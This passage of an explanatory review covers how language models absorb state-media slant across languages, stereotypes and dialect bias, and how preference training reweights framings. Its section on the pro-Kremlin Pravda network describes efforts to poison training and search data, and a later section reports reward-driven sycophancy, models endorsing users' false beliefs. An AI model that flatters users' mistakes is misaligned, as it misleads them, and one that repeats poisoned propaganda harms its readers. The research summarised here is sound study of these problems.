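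Censorship has a similar effect by removing competing text. Suppose a sentence about a leader continues with praise in 60 documents and with criticism in 40. If censors delete 30 of the critical documents, the share with praise rises from 60 percent to about 86 percent (60 of 70) without any new propaganda. This effect is an inference, since the team didn't test the removal of critical text separately.

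Official media is also easy to collect. State outlets rarely charge readers, while many independent publishers have paywalls or block AI crawlers. The think tank FDD (2026) says the same difference in access leads chatbots that search the web to send users to state media.

The language of the question matters because a model splits Chinese and English into different tokens. The model links what it learns from official Chinese prose mostly to Chinese tokens, so a question in Chinese draws on it more. The training experiment supports this account. Scripted news in simplified Chinese had its largest effects on answers in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with it. English answers also became more favorable, but to a lesser extent.

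### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from official Chinese media, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The team asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and the political system in both languages. They translated the answers so that both appeared in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favorable one without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. On average, 75.3 percent of them chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

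With a language model as the judge and a larger set of questions, the share for China was 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The larger model in each family showed the larger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. These models are all American. DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer also has legal duties about political content, gave a more favorable answer about China than GPT-4o in 99 percent of cases, in both languages.

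Questions written by researchers can be artificial ("Is Xi Jinping a dictator?"), so the team repeated the test with real ones. They took 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to a chatbot, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every commercial model was again more favorable in Chinese. Based on the team's figures, only about 1.7 percent of WildChat's Chinese conversations begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In nearly half of these, the user asks for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so the slant may reach readers who never used the chatbot.

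The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. This threshold excludes languages like Spanish, whose text comes from many countries with different media laws. The team asked the models about each country in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, as measured by the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in the national language favored the country. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the two GPT models were somewhat less favorable in the national language than in English.

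The score is a rough measure of support for a government, because the judge chose the answer more favorable to the country and some of the questions were about opposition politicians. But the pattern seems current. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team in Good Authority, shows it again for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

### Other explanations

A correlation across 37 countries leaves room for other causes, and Waight and colleagues tested several:

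- **Politeness:** Some languages might simply produce warmer answers. But when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. Languages of countries with little press freedom were still somewhat kinder to China.
- **The English baseline:** The gap could come from English answers that favor free countries. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave much the same result, except for Claude Sonnet when the baseline was Chinese.
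- **The judge:** GPT-4o or Claude might judge badly. Switching judges changed little in the 37-country study, and correcting the scores with human labels changed little in the Chinese one.

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, regardless of what the state does, and this is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. The training experiment is the best evidence against it, because official text had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap in ChatGPT comes from official text and how much from ordinary opinion. The two are hard to separate because the state also influences opinion. Post-training is another possible cause. If a company trains its model more carefully in English, the answers could differ between languages even with balanced training text. The team accepts that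 each study has other possible explanations, and argues that media control best fits all six. That seems reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the size is still unknown.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss influence that reaches its English answers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a test in which testers asked models in English for material critical of governments. The models refused 14 percent of requests about permissive countries and 34 percent about restrictive ones. According to Fortune (2026), the board could not determine the cause, but suggested biases in the training data and companies' caution about legal risk as possible explanations.

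### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, September 2026) suggests that the effect of language extends beyond state control. Chupilkin had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The statements come in pairs, such as one that blames NATO's expansion for the war and one that blames Russia's expansionism. The score is the average agreement with the Russian side minus that with the Ukrainian side, so −100 is fully pro-Ukrainian and 0 is balanced.

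The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin then averaged the scores of each country's official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores had more favorable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), supported Ukraine less in UN votes (0.38 across 183) and gave it less aid relative to their economies (−0.71 between score and aid across 41 donors).

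Poland and the Baltic states are among the most pro-Ukrainian countries on this measure, and their governments don't script the news. Models probably absorb the prevailing view among people who write in a language, and state control is one of several things that determine that view.

The scores for small languages may be misleading. A model that processes a statement poorly may give middling ratings to both sides, which moves its score towards zero and looks like a lean towards Russia on this scale. Automatic tools also produced and checked the translations. These problems could explain part of the result in Sango, but probably not the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian. Chupilkin did not examine any training text and offers information warfare only as a possible explanation.

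### Propaganda written for models

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that China wrote its official news with chatbots in mind. The Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, may be different. According to the journal Riddle, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found that the network publishes about three million articles a year in many languages and has almost no real readers. The network copies nearly all of them from Russian state media and pro-government blogs. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's main purpose is to get propaganda into AI systems, which it calls "LLM grooming".

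In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. The test used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. It can't show that the claims came from training, because a chatbot with web search can find a Pravda article seconds before it answers. The passage of the report that Meduza (2025) quotes is about chatbots' "retrieved data."

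In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a small audit and found little evidence of grooming. They think chatbots occasionally refer to Kremlin-linked sites because few other pages exist on some subjects. If they are right, adding reliable reporting on those subjects would help more than searching for poisoned training text.

Later evidence shows that the network's text can at least reach a training corpus. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found Pravda articles and material from Glassbridge, a pro-Beijing network, in Common Crawl, and reported signs that models have absorbed some of it. Presence in Common Crawl is only weak evidence that a model was trained on the text, however, because developers such as Olmo's filter out or deduplicate most crawled pages. A network that mostly republishes existing articles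 should lose much of its text at that stage.

Translations would be more likely to remain after duplicates are removed. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text online and is used mainly in one country. Three million articles a year are very few compared with the English web, but even a small share of them could matter in a language with few independent news sites. NewsGuard's overall figure of 33 percent can't show whether that has happened. To find out, researchers would have to search the training text of small languages for the network's phrases, then train models with and without them.

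## Stereotypes that fine-tuning removes and those it leaves

A model picks up ideas about social groups much as it picks up official slogans. If writers often mention women near nursing, it learns the link even if no sentence states it. Companies train their chatbots not to express prejudice, and this has worked fairly well when someone asks about a group directly. It has worked much less well on associations that appear only indirectly, such as when a model judges people by how they write.

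### How a model learns an association and exaggerates it

Programs far simpler than a language model can learn stereotypes by counting which words occur near each other. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reviews studies in which such programs, trained on ordinary text, reproduced associations that psychologists find in people. The same mechanism affects words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but it sounds slightly negative because people mostly write about the causes of damage, chaos and illness.

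A model that copied its text faithfully would already pass on these associations, and the way a product chooses words can exaggerate them. Suppose that 70 percent of the texts about a job imply that the worker is a man, and that the model has learned exactly this share. If the product draws words at random according to the model's probabilities, 70 percent of its answers will describe a man. If it always takes the likeliest word, all of them will. Many products use something in between, controlled by a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of men becomes

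0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

At 0.7 it is about 77 percent. None of this requires further training, and a user who asks only once can't see that the model had an alternative.

The pictures that image generators produce can differ greatly from reality. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (*Gender Disparities* in the table below) compares 100 pictures per job from each of three generators with the people who run US hospitals.

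| Share of men (*Gender Disparities*) | Real hospitals | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 73% | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| Chief financial officers | 65% | 100% | 84% | 42% |
| Chief medical officers | 86% | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| Chief nursing officers | 9% | 46% | 7% | 38% |

For the first three jobs, which are mostly held by men, OpenAI's DALL-E showed only men. But it also showed men as almost half of the nursing chiefs, when 91 percent of the real ones are women, so exaggerating the majority in each job can't fully explain the results. DALL-E may simply have associated leadership with men. Pictures of executives on the web may also show a larger share of men than hospitals employ, in which case DALL-E exaggerated its training data less than this comparison with hospital staff suggests.

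Good evidence shows that online material is distorted in this way. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied age because they could check online portrayals against official statistics. US census data show no clear age difference between working women and men, but women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In GPT-2 Large, an early base model from OpenAI, the social roles most associated with men were also most associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles and other social categories).

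The team then had GPT-4o mini, a small model behind ChatGPT, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Most prompts included one of 16 female or 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. Because only the name changed, this is evidence that the name caused these differences, but it doesn't show whether the model exaggerated patterns in its training text or merely repeated them.

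When the same model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants got higher scores. Each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, which adds up to little more than one point over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. A company that used these scores might therefore favor women for junior jobs and pass them over for senior ones.

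### Categories that come with the text

A model also learns from its corpus which categories to sort people into. English text mostly divides people into women and men, and much English writing about race uses American labels. *AI and inclusion in simulation education and leadership* describes what happened in November 2024 when researchers had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude invent professional profiles for many countries. Among ChatGPT's 850 profiles of instructors who teach with simulations, one person was non-binary. Claude's 520 profiles included none. Gemini listed 72 of 644 people as non-binary or "other".

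About 99 percent of the ChatGPT profiles fell under four labels: White, Asian, Black, and Hispanic or Latin. Each label had between 21 and 29 percent of the profiles, which looks like an attempt at balance. But a model can treat these four groups fairly and still leave out distinctions that people use to describe themselves, such as caste in India or language in Switzerland.

The left–right axis has a similar effect in politics. A chatbot that gives "both sides" of a dispute will tend to give a left-wing view and a right-wing one, and someone who wants a larger welfare state and strict limits on migration may not recognize their own view in either. Researchers often use the same categories as the models, as did those who sorted the training corpora into left, right and neutral. Pan, Raj and Zhu point out in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* that bias tests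 usually look for associations specified in advance, so they have trouble finding unexpected ones. Most of the tests below offer the model two groups and a list of traits, so they can detect a preference for one group but not which groups the model never mentions.

### What training removes

Post-training seems to reduce open hostility between groups. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all of the base models favored their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did. The comparison is correlational, since the models may also differ in other ways.

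Chat models also do well on direct questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 existing tests of bias. Some of the questions describe two unemployed people, one Black and one white, and ask who didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When the question didn't contain enough information to decide, GPT-4 correctly gave that as its answer 98 percent of the time.

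### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is an influential study of the stereotypes that remain after this training. It adapts a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and rate the speakers. It mainly uses 2,019 tweets in African American Language, which many training filters disproportionately remove, and pairs each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

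The researchers placed each version in a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". For each adjective, they compared the two probabilities. In its basic form, the score is the average over all pairs of

log [ *P*(adjective | dialect version) / *P*(adjective | standard version) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the dialect version and 0.001 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. Race never appears in the prompt, and the meaning stays the same, so any difference comes from the grammar, vocabulary and spelling. Another version of the experiment used unpaired tweets, which is closer to real use because speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar overall.

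All the models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with negative traits. The adjectives they chose were less favorable than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in a series of surveys going back to 1933. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when those words were in the dialect and 62.1 percent when they were in standard English. They sentenced defendants guilty of murder to death 27.7 percent of the time when the defendants used the dialect and 22.8 percent when they used standard English. The models showed no comparable prejudice against Appalachian English or text full of random errors, so a general bias against nonstandard writing doesn't explain the result.

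Asked openly about African Americans, the newer models were very positive. Hofmann and colleagues examined how this contrast arose by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human ratings of answers. They rated how favorable the top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2:

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
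| Text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the two rows grew from 1.37 to 2.08 points because the open portrayal improved while the hidden one stayed about the same. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training hides the prejudice without removing it. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the prejudice exists, because OpenAI changed more than human feedback between the two models. Each average is also based on only nine prompts, too few to rule out a modest improvement in the second row.

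Their explanation is still plausible. People who rate chatbot answers recognize open racism and mark it down, but common sets of ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat two dialects alike. The training text also contains mockery of Black speech, including the imitations by company accounts found in C4. Preference training may even worsen the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were about 4 percent less accurate on text in this dialect and often scored white-associated English higher.

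More recent models have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. They measured the difference as Cohen's *d*, the average gap between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard version as more articulate, with a *d* of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The difference in determination was negligible.

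Showing a model both versions of a tweet together generally widened the gaps, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for products that rank job applicants or essays against one another. Part of the increase could come from the setup, since two tweets with the same meaning differ in little except dialect. But a hiring tool that compares similar applications would face the same situation.

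Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier finding that explicit prompts produce more favorable responses. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann's team named a race, while Kondapally's named a dialect. Post-training has done a lot to make models describe African Americans favorably, but probably much less to make them describe the dialect favorably.

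Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the standard version. This shrank the gaps on about half of the traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but it widened others, and the results in side-by-side comparisons were inconsistent.

### Word associations

Dialect is one of several indirect cues. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in eight chat models, with a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names or group labels after each. For gender and science, the score is

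(share of the girl's words that are from the humanities) + (share of the boy's words that are from science) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a completely stereotyped answer and 0 is an unbiased one. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned five humanities words and two science words to "girl" and the reverse to "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1. The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more.

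The test is artificial because its instructions don't allow the answer that neither label fits. But a balanced answer is always possible, and the models never refused, although they refused about 20 percent of the time in a related test that involved decisions about people. This suggests that the models don't treat a list of words as a sensitive request.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model follow human values, increased bias on word association tasks. They looked inside the models for an explanation and found that, when the context was ambiguous, aligned models were less likely to represent race in their early layers. If a model treats "black" as a color, its training against racism probably doesn't take effect.

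That account fits what happens when models reason before they answer. Apsel and Jones repeated Bai's task in 2026 on 15 of the stereotypes. With reasoning switched on, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, although these are different models. The scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 barely changed, but Llama was only told to think step by step.

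The drop was largest for the association between race and guilt, and close to zero for skin tone, where "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. Reasoning also had no such effect on neutral words like "cause". It therefore seems more likely to help some models detect a stereotype that their post-training taught them to avoid than to weaken learned associations in general. The gap between open and indirect bias has narrowed a good deal in some models, but none of the four reached zero. All four date from 2025 or earlier, and the best systems at the end of 2026 may do better.

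Models can also use reasoning to justify a stereotype. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on medical versions of the task. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a lower average score than its standard one (0.32 against 0.47), but its written reasoning sometimes included justifications for a biased choice, such as a claim that a group of patients had a history of not following treatment. A simple instruction to be fair lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.26 on average.

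### Do these tests predict decisions?

A biased word list harms nobody by itself, so Bai and colleagues built a second test to see whether a model that produces one also makes biased decisions about people. The model writes short profiles of two people, such as Julia and Ben, then decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. When it did both tests in one prompt, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 73 percent.

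This probably overstates the link between word associations and decisions in real use. The decisions mirror the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that has just written down its associations may stay consistent with them. The bias also shrank when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It said yes 91 percent of the time when asked whether a female student should study science, compared with 100 percent for the humanities.

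The medical study gives more reason to doubt that association tests predict discrimination in decisions. Its models strongly associated poorer patients with negative traits (0.56) but discriminated against them relatively little in decisions (0.12). For religion, the associations were weaker (0.18) but the discrimination was greater (0.40). Someone who used the association test to decide where to look for harm would have checked income before religion.

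The odds ratios that Jia and colleagues report are all below 1, from 0.055 for gender to 0.166 for race, so higher association scores went with fewer discriminatory decisions, although their abstract states the opposite. They suggest that obvious stereotypes trigger a model's safety training while subtle ones get past it. But a variable coded the wrong way round could also produce relationships this strong and surprising, so it would be unwise to rely on them until someone repeats the analysis.

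Psychologists have argued for years about whether the human version of the test predicts behavior, and the evidence on models is no more settled. An association score is useful as a warning of a possible problem. A better way to learn whether a hiring or triage tool discriminates is to change only the name, group or dialect in a realistic file and compare the tool's results. In a small check of this kind using anonymized hospital records, Jia and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o's recommendations shifted when they changed the patients' demographic labels.

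### Overcorrection and flat portrayals

Developers can also overcorrect for stereotypes. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and got pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google meant the tuning to keep the generator from drawing a white man whenever the user didn't specify otherwise.

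A picture of a German soldier of 1943 can be checked against historical fact, but a picture of a finance chief can accurately show either a woman or a man. Only the share of each over many pictures can be compared with reality. Google's Imagen showed men in 42 percent of its pictures of hospital finance chiefs, while the true figure is 65 percent. It also showed far fewer men among medical chiefs than there are in reality, and far more among nursing chiefs. Across all four jobs studied, half of its pictures were of men. A general push towards equal numbers would produce this pattern, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on whether the user wants to see hospitals as they are.

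In text, overcorrection takes the form of uniform praise. When Hofmann's team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the leading adjectives were all positive, including "brilliant". This is kinder than "lazy", but it still treats millions of people as alike.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) examines the use of chatbots as substitutes for people in surveys and product tests. The researchers compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. They conclude that models told to answer as a member of a group both misrepresent the group and make its members too similar. Web pages seldom identify their writers, so a model has trouble distinguishing what a group's members write from what others write about them.

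The flattening adds to a more general loss of variety in chat models, but it harms minority groups in particular. A company that asks a chatbot how blind customers would use its website may get one sensible, sympathetic answer and never hear from the blind customers who disagree with it. The paper also warns that prompts of this kind treat an identity as if it determined what a person thinks. Describing the group more favorably wouldn't solve that, because the prompt already treats group membership as the explanation for the answer.

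## How training on preferences reweights framings

Post-training has changed how models describe a named group much more than it has changed what they associate with the group's dialect. This fits how preference training works, which changes a model only where some of its answers score higher than others. Even a slight difference in scores can have a large effect on framings.

### From comparisons to rewards

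In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward *r*, and that raters pick answer A over answer B with probability

P = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

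Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Solving for it gives

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln [P / (1 − P)]

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers about homelessness, where A attributes it to rents and B to addiction. If they pick A 55 times out of 100, the reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

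The raters may split 55 to 45 because they belong to two camps that disagree strongly, or because they hardly care and choose almost at random. A Bradley–Terry model produces the same reward gap in both cases.

### From rewards to a new distribution

Training on reward alone would be drastic. In Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the opening example is a 51 to 49 split among raters. A model that only maximized reward would always give the answer that the 51 percent prefer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which in practice is usually the base model after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximizes

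average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_base(y|x) is the starting model's probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

Four steps lead to the best possible π:

1. Multiply the whole expression by β, which doesn't change where its maximum lies. It becomes the average, over the new model's answers, of β·r(x,y) − ln[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)].
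2. Because β·r is the logarithm of exp(β·r), this equals the average of −ln[π(y|x) / (π_base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x,y)))].
3. The product π_base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x,y)) is not yet a probability, because its values over all answers need not add up to 1. Divide it by their sum, Z, and call the result π*.
4. The expression is now ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*). The new model has no influence on Z, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

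The ideal trained model is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x,y))

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Papers use β in two opposite ways. In the formula above and in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a larger β means more optimization pressure. In the work by Xiao's team and in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), β multiplies the penalty instead, so it equals 1 divided by the β above. Slocum and colleagues also show that direct preference optimization, the method behind Olmo 3, has the same ideal result without using a separate reward model.

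### What a 55 to 45 preference can do

With only two framings, the formula multiplies the odds of A against B by (55/45) to the power β. The share of answers that use A then depends on how common A was to begin with:

| Share of A in the base model | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 98% |

In the first row, raters chose the addiction framing 45 percent of the time, yet at β = 30 it appears in only about one answer in 400. A slight majority among raters can thus nearly eliminate a framing. In the second row, a framing that the base model rarely used becomes the norm.

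In theory, typical training settings are enough to produce these pressures. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set the penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, equivalent to a β of 10 to 100. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 percent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent education, 15 percent a basic income and 10 percent lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards match these shares and the base model gives each answer equal probability, the trained model will choose the minimum wage more than 99.99 percent of the time at a β of 10.

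Real models won't follow the table exactly. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and reward models use different scales, so the same β can produce different amounts of pressure. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early limits the damage without removing its cause, because training still moves the model toward a lopsided optimum.

No single β makes the model match its raters on every question. At β = 1, it matches them only if the base model was evenly split. In the second row, a β of about 12 would bring the rent framing to 55 percent, but the same β would push it to 92 percent on a question where the base model was evenly split. Xiao and colleagues stress that this problem remains even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

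Both teams propose rewarding variety directly. Xiao's version replaces the usual penalty with a term that favors spreading probability over many answers, and in theory it reproduces the raters' split exactly. In tests on two small models, it reduced the distance from the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 percent. Slocum's version has separate settings for variety and closeness to the starting model. It worked best between the standard method and exact proportions, because quality fell when variety was very high.

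Letting the majority win can also be reasonable. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the Anthropic dataset used by Slocum and colleagues, who think much of this disagreement was noise. If a few raters choose a wrong answer by clicking carelessly, the model shouldn't produce that answer in proportion to their clicks. But the formula also favors the majority view when raters disagree about the causes of homelessness.

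### How raters' bias becomes sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues use the reweighting formula to predict how preference training will change any behavior. Let *g* be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the share of answers with *g* = 1 is Cov(*g*, exp(β·r)) / Z

The covariance is positive if the base model's answers that show the behavior tend to have a larger exponential weight than its other answers. For the rare framing in the table at β = 10, setting B's reward to zero gives A a weight of 7.44 and B a weight of 1. The covariance is then 0.1 × 0.9 × (7.44 − 1) = 0.58, and Z is 1.64. Dividing the covariance by Z gives a rise of 35 percentage points, from 10 to 45 percent. If the base model never produced the framing, the covariance would be zero, so preference training of this ideal kind can amplify a framing but can't introduce one.

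Preference training amplifies framings that correlate with higher ratings, whatever the reason for the correlation. If raters like long answers, and the longer answers about homelessness happen to discuss housing policy, training will make that framing more common even if no rater had a view on it.

Shapira's team applies this to sycophancy, which they measure as agreement with a user's false belief. The user may state the belief or only imply it, for instance by asking why experts lie about climate change. Under weak pressure, training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. To relate this difference to raters' choices, the team considers only pairs with one answer of each kind and averages ln[P / (1 − P)], where P is the probability that raters pick the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average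 equals the difference in average reward.

Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs and still produce a reward that favors correction on average, if the few pairs in which they prefer correction are much more one-sided. For example, if agreement wins nine pairs by 55 to 45 and loses a tenth by 1 to 99, the nine contribute log-odds of about 0.20 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is negative.

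Raters who favor whatever the user seems to believe will reward a rent framing for one user and an addiction framing for another. This bias doesn't favor one political side, so a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of user won't cancel it out.

To measure how common the problem is, the team took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 percent.

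The team then tested whether the gap predicts behavior. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N). As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is a fairly easy test, since a reward model both measured the gap and chose the answers. A model trained with full reinforcement learning, which is closer to what happens in products, was also more sycophantic than its predecessor. OpenAI's account of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 fits this explanation.

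To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level, and prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model with this penalty. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement, and they acknowledge that selective framing makes neutrality hard to distinguish from mild endorsement.

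The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum. The link to raters' average bias is guaranteed only under weak optimization pressure. Under strong pressure, a few answers that agree with the user and have extremely high rewards can reverse the prediction. All the experiments use questions with a correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence about framings, where several answers can be accurate.

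### Who the raters are

If small majorities matter this much, so does the choice of raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's raters as largely white crowd workers. It also notes that ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, presumably to train later reward models. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having users judge answers to their own questions produces more sycophancy than using independent raters, because users who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that matches it. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture.

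An experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) supports the more general point that different raters produce different models. It compared models fine-tuned on feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black raters. Models trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than those trained on men's (*p* = 0.002), and the pattern was consistent across seven model architectures. But the effects were narrow, in that training on women's judgments of toxicity did not noticeably change how emotionally aware the answers were.

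Many ratings may not express a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. When a majority flips, the reward gap changes sign, and optimization then amplifies the opposite answer.

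Written guidelines are the usual remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends specific rules for cases where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and regular checks that raters still apply the same standard. Guidelines make ratings more consistent, but they give their author a lot of influence. Suppose a rule requires raters to prefer answers that mention structural causes, and they follow it 90 percent of the time. The reward gap is then ln(90/10), or 2.2, which is eleven times the gap from the 55 to 45 split, so the raters' own mild preferences would hardly matter.

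### Values that come with the reward model

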